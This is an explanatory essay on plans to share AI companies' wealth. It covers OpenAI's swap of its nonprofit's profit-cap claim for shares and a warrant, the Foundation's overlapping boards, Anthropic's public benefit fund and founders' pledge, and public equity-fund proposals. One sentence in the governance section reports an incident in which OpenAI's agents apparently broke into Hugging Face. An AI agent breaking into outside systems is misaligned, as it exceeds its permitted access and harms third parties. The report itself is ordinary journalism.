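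The old claim also loses value because it would have paid later. Suppose OpenAI pays out $50 billion a year for 20 years, $1 trillion in all, and the caps stay fixed. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would have received nothing until the sixth year, while a 26% stake pays $13 billion a year from the first year. The old claim still pays 2.8 times as much in total. If the nonprofit discounts future money at 10% a year, the old claim is worth $225 billion today and the stake $111 billion, so the ratio falls to about 2.

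The Foundation can also sell shares without waiting for a payout, an advantage Taylor (2025) stressed in *Built to benefit everyone*. The discounting example suggests that being able to sell early is worth a lot, but not enough by itself to make up for the loss if OpenAI does extremely well.

### What the warrant adds

OpenAI's answer to the complaint about extreme success is the warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would be October 2040 if the period began when the deal closed, and the price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" and says the Foundation gets more of it the further the price is above the threshold when the warrant expires. It has not published the threshold price or the number of shares, and TheZvi objected at the time that outsiders couldn't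 tell what "significant" meant.

The tenfold test applies to the share price, not the company's total value. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth $5 trillion to meet the test. The 2026 funding round increases the number of shares by about a sixth, which raises that figure to about $5.8 trillion. Large dividends could also keep the Foundation from reaching the milestone, because a share is worth less after the company pays out cash. Some warrants adjust for this, but OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation's does.

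A tax filing that became public in December 2026 valued the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, which gives a clue to the warrant's size. The standard formula for pricing options estimates the value of a right to buy a share from the current price, the purchase price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price tends to swing. If the Foundation can buy at ten times the October 2025 price, interest rates are 4.5%, and the share price swings by about 60% a year, which is high but not unusual for a young technology company, then the right to buy one share was worth about half as much as a share. On those assumptions, $26.8 billion would correspond to rights over roughly 9% of the company. The estimate rises to 13% with swings of 50% and falls to 8% with swings of 70%. The filing may rest on quite different assumptions, so this is only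 a rough guide.

Suppose the warrant covers 10% and OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, with no new shares. The Foundation would gain 10% of the $5 trillion above the milestone, or $500 billion. With its 26% stake, it would have a total of $3.1 trillion, compared with $9.7 trillion under fixed caps.

The Information, citing a person involved in the talks, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. That would fit OpenAI's description only if the Foundation can buy its shares well below the milestone price. Even then, the warrant would fall far short of replacing the old claim. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.7 trillion under fixed caps, while its 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. Under the old claim, it would also have received every dollar above $5 trillion, so a warrant that starts at that point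 could not close the gap.

The warrant matters more if the caps were all growing. After 15 increases in the caps, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth about $860 billion at a $5 trillion valuation, less than its new shares alone.

### What the exchange means for a windfall

A firm at the Windfall Clause's threshold would earn 1% of GWP in a year, or about $1.2 trillion at today's prices. If OpenAI earned that much and paid it all out, one year's payouts would be more than three times the break-even point with fixed caps. Five years' payouts would exceed the highest figure in the table of rising caps. Once everyone else had reached their caps, the nonprofit would have received the whole $1.2 trillion every year, compared with about $300 billion a year from a 26% stake.

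That is still far more than the roughly $11 billion the Windfall Clause would have collected, so the Foundation has kept a large claim on a windfall. But it gave up the cap's unusual feature, a claim that would have grown to nearly everything if OpenAI became extremely successful.

For most charities this would be a sensible trade. A hospital choosing between a certain $130 billion and a small chance of several trillion should probably take the $130 billion, since it would soon run out of good ways to spend the rest. But OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and its old claim, like the Windfall Clause, served as a kind of insurance against one company capturing much of the world's income. The nonprofit has in effect exchanged most of that insurance for money it can use now.

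### What the Foundation owns and gives away

The tax filing, which The New York Times obtained, valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. This makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

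The Foundation can spend very little of this today. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that most of the wealth exists on paper. It is also all in one company, so if OpenAI's share price fell by a third, the shares alone would lose more than $46 billion of their end-2025 value.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. Almost all of it seems to have come from one $40.5 million round for nonprofits. Comparing the year's giving with year-end assets is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months when the year ended.

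Its commitments are much larger:

- In October 2025 it announced an initial $25 billion for health and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning work to help society cope with the risks of AI.
- In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion to help with the job losses it expects from AI, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*.
- By early December 2026, according to 金融界, it had approved $1 billion of grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

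At that pace the Foundation would need almost 17 years to commit the first $25 billion. A new foundation needs time to hire staff and find good projects. But OpenAI justified the exchange by the value of having money before AGI arrives, and that argument gets weaker each year the Foundation spends less than 1% of what it owns.

### How independent the Foundation is

The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the company's directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that its power to choose the board comes from a special "Class N" share. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, presented this as a risk that OpenAI should disclose to investors before it goes public. For the Foundation's mission it is an advantage,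 since the Foundation can sell shares to fund grants without losing control.

It is less clear whether the Foundation would use that control against the company's wishes. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the two states' deadline for a second separate director. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. When the recapitalization closed, eight of nine directors sat on both boards, so the overlap fell only from 89% to 82% after a year of appointments.

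OpenAI says its nonprofit and company share directors so that the mission and commercial success "advance together", and to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who attend the company's meetings learn about a risky product early, while a separate board might hear of it only if managers chose to tell it. Two boards that disagreed could also leave the company without clear direction in an emergency. But Kolter and Christiano attend the company's meetings as observers without a vote, which suggests that directors can stay informed without belonging to both boards.

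The overlap matters most when the Foundation's interests differ from those of other shareholders. For example, the same people decide whether the company issues shares that shrink the Foundation's stake and whether the Foundation objects.

The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published a year after the agreement with California, judged that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also lists business ties that the directors are supposed to police. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI partner. The report card was written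 by campaigners, but much of this evidence comes from documents in Musk's lawsuit. It shows that several of OpenAI's leaders have other interests to weigh, but not that any of these deals were bad for OpenAI.

Some critics think the Foundation's control exists only on paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called it "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. That is a slight overstatement, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But the board took him back within five days, after almost all the employees had threatened to leave and most of the directors had agreed to go. The episode therefore supports Weissman's broader point, because a legal right to replace the company's leaders is worth much less if the staff and investors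 won't accept its use.

Aguilar asked in the Chronicle whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI answers such doubts mostly by pointing to the Foundation's formal powers over directors and product releases. The Foundation does have these powers, but the report card expresses doubt that the safety committee has the staff to use them, and repeats a warning from Not For Private Gain about relying on a handful of part-time directors.

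The new shares also give the Foundation a financial reason to hesitate before halting a model. If a halt lowered OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $18 billion at the February 2026 valuation, more than 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Under the caps, the nonprofit had little money at stake unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. OpenAI describes the new arrangement as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". This helps the Foundation make grants, because growth pays for them, but it is a drawback for safety decisions, where the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests now has to cover the Foundation's own.

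Outsiders can do little about this except complain to the two attorneys general. Bonta's office told EyesOnOpenAI in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, and it has separately said that it is investigating the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

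## Pledged shares and proposed public funds

OpenAI exchanged its nonprofit's claim on excess profits for shares, and several other plans also use shares. The Windfall Clause and the profit cap applied to money that a company had already earned or paid out. By 2026, people who wanted to share AI wealth were mostly discussing part ownership of the companies.

One reason is that leading developers have become very valuable without making a profit. Anthropic, for instance, would still owe nothing under the clause. Yet the price it set in November for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market, valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A 5% stake was worth $75 billion at that price, but it would lose value if Anthropic's profits fell short of investors' expectations.

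### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman had proposed a national version of this in March 2021, in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do more and more of the work that people are paid for, so that income would shift towards whoever owned companies and land. He therefore wanted to tax those two things instead of labour. His American Equity Fund would collect, every year,

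- 2.5% of the market value of each company above a certain size, paid in shares
- 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars

Every American over 18 would get an equal payment, partly in cash and partly in shares.

Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. His estimate was lower, about $13,500, because he assumed the taxes would reduce the value of the companies and land.

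Altman's fund would pay a very different sum from the $49 a person in the Windfall Clause's $5 trillion example. The money would come from taxing a whole country's wealth, whether or not any AI company earned a windfall, and would go only to that country's adults.

Like O'Keefe, he preferred market value to profit as the basis, because companies can disguise their profits, defer them or move them abroad. If citizens kept all the shares they received, they would own about 5% of each large company after two years and 22% after ten.

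Altman saw that voters might keep raising the rate to pay themselves more. He suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted range of rates, and said the tax on companies had to stay well below their average rate of growth. The tax would also be hard to apply in practice. Unlike listed companies, private ones have no daily market price, so they would have to agree on their value with the tax office each year. Landowners would have to find cash to pay tax on land they had not sold.

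### What Anthropic pledged

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the IPO. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The board may then add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

The initial 5% is five times the fraction that Google promised its foundation in 2004. At the IPO price, it is worth nearly as much as the $79 billion Anthropic set out to raise for itself by offering about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

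How much the fund could eventually hold depends on how one reads the sentence about 50% increases. If each increase builds on the last, the board could add shares when the company reached 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then about 3.4 times. The company would have passed five of these steps by the time it reached ten times the baseline, so the fund could hold 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%. If each increase instead equals half of the original baseline, the steps would come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. The company would have passed eighteen steps by the same point, so the fund could hold 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%.

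| Company's value | Largest stake if the steps compound | Largest stake if they are counted from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the baseline | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

The last row suggests that Anthropic meant the steps to compound, since nobody can own 101% of a company. But a limit elsewhere in the terms would make the other reading workable. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the gap between the two readings at ten times that value, 15% versus 41%, would be about $3.9 trillion.

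KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* noted that the baseline was still secret when the plan came out. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the IPO price was already high enough for the first increase, and the board could give the fund 7%, worth $105 billion. If the baseline is the IPO valuation, Anthropic's value must reach $2.25 trillion before the first increase.

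Anthropic promised to publish the thresholds in the following months. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the IPO, describes the voting rights of each class of stock at length but does not mention the fund.

It is also unclear whether stockholders have approved the plan. Anthropic was still seeking their approval on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). On 16 November, two days before the company set its IPO price, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) still described the 5% as a pledge. The timing matters because the IPO changed who controls the vote. Under the structure in the registration document, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. After the IPO, the founders could approve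 the fund by themselves if an ordinary majority is enough.

The board's discretion over the later 2% steps is less worrying than it would be at most companies, because trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of Anthropic's directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Still, making the steps optional makes them a much weaker promise. They are the only part of the plan that resembles a windfall clause, since they would increase the public's percentage if Anthropic became extraordinarily successful.

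The pledge counts against the prediction that a firm close to a windfall would refuse to share it, though how much Anthropic has given up is a separate question. It offered shares worth tens of billions of dollars when investors were already paying for the chance of a windfall. Its status as a public benefit corporation probably helped. Asking stockholders first also protects the directors, since investors who voted for a gift would have little ground to object later.

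### A fund that belongs to the company

Anthropic is setting up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns outright. The fund owns 5% of Anthropic, so Anthropic indirectly owns part of itself. As long as the fund keeps those shares, the other stockholders still indirectly own the whole company. Accountants treat shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent much as if the parent had bought them back. The stockholders give something up only when the fund gives shares or money to someone else.

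Brian Mittendorf, accounting chair at Ohio State University, similarly said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). The tax treatment is consistent with this, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only once it passes the shares to a public charity.

American law requires a private foundation to distribute at least 5% of its assets each year, which would be about $3.75 billion on $75 billion. An LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Its owner can also change or dissolve it unless its governing agreement prevents that. Anthropic has not yet published the agreement's terms.

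Anthropic says it chose this form for its flexibility. It mentions large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", with workers who lose out to AI as its main example. Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a charity could not make some payments of this kind, but that such payments put the fund in a "gray area" because it is harder to tell how the public benefits. There is also a legal reason, which the company has not given. Tax rules generally stop a private foundation from keeping more than a small part of a business that its insiders control, which would be awkward for a fund made up entirely of Anthropic shares.

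So the LLC is a defensible choice, but it leaves outsiders with very few firm details. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not named the fund's overseers or any recipients, or given a date for the first payment. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused the company of courting public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge and recommended giving the money to effective existing nonprofits, but found it hard to say more about something "so abstract".

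Anthropic could address most of these complaints while keeping the LLC. It could give the shares to an independent trustee, or sign a contract that set a minimum yearly payout and let an outside body enforce it. Either would bring the fund close to the version of the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe came to prefer, in which the firm issues shares to a trust when it signs.

Without something of that sort, the public would have to rely on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which gives the public no right to sue. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance the public benefit against other interests. The experts Ortutay interviewed also thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told her the real test would come if the public benefit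 became costly.

### The founders' 80%

Anthropic says that the company, its co-founders and its employees will together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes, before any of the 2% additions. That total includes the 5% for the fund, so about 15%, worth $225 billion at the IPO price, would come from individuals.

Much of that depends on a pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to donate 80% of their wealth. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, explained the pledge in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in June, saying that philanthropy was part of how the founders thought the company should be run.

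Under the pledges, the founders would give up a great deal of money but keep control of Anthropic. Their 50.1% vote comes from a share that has no economic rights and belongs to a company they jointly own, whatever happens to their other stock. Buyers in the IPO got one vote a share. Only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock was for sale, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

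A personal pledge is also hard to enforce. A pledge to a particular charity gives that charity a claim, but if a founder made only a general promise to give away most of a fortune and then backed out, probably nobody could sue. Many rich people do keep such promises, though, and seven colleagues who have made the same one in public may find it embarrassing to break it.

Larks objected that the Windfall Clause might make winning more attractive to a chief executive with strong views about charity. That objection applies more directly to the pledge by Anthropic's founders, because they can choose the causes themselves instead of leaving the choice to an independent distributor. The more Anthropic is worth, the more they will have to give. This doesn't make the pledge bad, since without it the founders would have kept both the money and the choice of how to use it. But it gives a rival who dislikes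 their causes no reason to worry less about losing to them.

Like Anthropic's founders, Elon Musk has pledged to donate shares, though he has tended to avoid conventional philanthropy. He pledged some of his SpaceX shares on 19 October, the day after Anthropic announced its fund.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI would rather see a fund that covers the whole economy. Its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would buy diversified, long-term assets whose value reflects the growth of AI companies and the businesses that adopt their technology. It would pay the returns directly to citizens, including those with no investments of their own. The fund would be separate from the OpenAI Foundation.

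A diversified fund has a clear advantage over a stake in one developer because nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits. If competition among developers drives prices down, most of the gains might go to hospitals, banks or manufacturers that use AI well. The public would then do better with small stakes in companies across many industries.

As EconoTimes pointed out, the proposal leaves open where the money would come from, and the fund's effect depends almost entirely on this. If the government bought shares at the market price with borrowed money, existing shareholders would lose nothing. The public would gain only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt, and taxpayers would bear the loss if prices collapsed. The fund can move wealth from AI's owners to everyone else only if it receives shares for less than they are worth, through a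 tax or a gift. Altman proposed a specific tax and rate in his 2021 essay, but OpenAI's 2026 paper includes neither.

A fund would also have to be very large to pay people much. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of 250 million adults $160 a year. To match the $13,500 in Altman's essay, it would need about $84 trillion, well above his figure for the combined value of all American companies at the time.

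### What Washington has discussed

Altman has talked to lawmakers of both parties about giving the public equity in AI companies. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported these talks but no legislation.

In July, President Trump said that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He told his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about", but declined to explain, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*.

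The word could cover a tax, a fee or a transfer of shares. Trump's administration has already taken shares in a company without a new law. In August 2025 it converted about $9 billion of grants and other funding for the chip maker Intel into a stake of roughly 10%. The government had leverage over Intel because the company was receiving public money. Anthropic and OpenAI depend instead on the government's export rules and its decisions about when they may release their models. A month before Trump's remark, the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models.

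A contribution negotiated under such pressure might raise a lot of money, but a company could offer shares in return for lenient treatment. A government that held the shares would lose money if strict regulation lowered their price. If the state owned a tenth of a $1.5 trillion developer and a safety rule lowered the share price by 10%, its stake would lose $15 billion in value. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same conflict of interest when it considers halting a model. The conflict would be much weaker for a fund that held small stakes in thousands of companies.

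Outside government, a nonprofit called the Windfall Trust works on how societies could share the gains from AI. One of the three distributors in the 2020 report had the same name and would have paid every living person an equal sum, but the nonprofit has no developer's windfall to hand out. Much of its work has been policy research, including the *Windfall Policy Atlas*, a catalogue of measures governments might adopt.

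### How the plans compare

The American Equity Fund stands in for public funds in this table because OpenAI's version has no stated source of money.

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's profit cap | Anthropic's fund | American Equity Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Annual profit above 0.1% of GWP | Payouts above investors' caps | Stockholder approval, then rises of 50% in value | A company's value passes a set size |
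| Amount | 1% to 50% of profit within each bracket | Everything above the caps | 5% of shares, plus optional steps of 2% | 2.5% of market value a year in shares, plus a land tax |
| How binding | A contract, had anyone signed | Contracts that OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate | A pledge by the company, with optional additions | A law that later governments could amend |
| Who decides how to use it | An independent distributor | The nonprofit's board | Anthropic, with governance still unpublished | Each citizen |
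| Who benefits | Potentially everyone in the world | Humanity, as the nonprofit interprets it | Recipients not yet named | American adults |
| Yield from a company worth $1.5 trillion that makes no profit and pays nothing out | Nothing | Nothing | $75 billion of shares, once | $37.5 billion of shares a year |

The $75 billion in the last row is the value of what Anthropic would set aside, but Anthropic is not required to pay any of it out. Altman's tax would take a similar stake in about two years and keep taking more after that.

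### Whether a voluntary promise is still easier than a tax

O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote that they were "thoroughly supportive of public solutions", but they thought a voluntary promise like the clause had some advantages over a tax or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It would be easier politically, because a firm could begin without waiting for any government. It could help people everywhere, whereas taxes mainly benefit citizens of the state that collects them. They also expected the best charities to do more good with each dollar than governments do.

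The claim about politics has turned out half right. Anthropic needed only its own board and stockholders to create its fund, and it announced the fund while officials in Washington were still hinting at theirs. But a voluntary approach reaches only the companies that volunteer. The clause attracted no known signatory, and Anthropic chose the size of its own contribution. A tax would apply to every large company in the country, including those least willing to share. It would also remove much of the worry that developers who share their profits will fall behind those who don't, at least among domestic competitors.

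The political case looks even weaker when the amounts are compared. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a firm earned $5 trillion and paid the full rate, the Treasury would get $1.05 trillion, more than twice the $488 billion the clause would collect. Under the 2020 brackets, the clause would take more than the existing tax only if one firm's profit exceeded about 11% of GWP. Companies usually find ways to pay less than 21%, but even at half that rate, the tax would raise slightly more than the clause in the $5 trillion example. A modest change in corporate tax could therefore matter more than a signed clause in all but the most extreme cases.

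Governments can also cut payments established by law. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. This dividend is probably the closest existing model for what Altman and OpenAI propose. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend had to compete for money in the budget like any other programme. A contract with a private distributor would at least have given someone the right to sue.

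The concern about global reach has held up best. Trump spoke of the people of "our country", Altman's 2021 plan would pay American adults, and OpenAI's would pay citizens. About one person in 25 lives in the United States, and workers in the Philippines or Kenya may lose jobs to the same systems as workers in Ohio. The Philippine and Kenyan governments could tax AI services sold within their borders but could not easily tax the shares of a company in San Francisco.

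A voluntary fund could pay them. Anthropic has left itself free to do this with its fund but has not said that it will. If the fund sold its whole stake at the IPO price and divided the money equally among everyone alive, each person would get a single payment of about $9.
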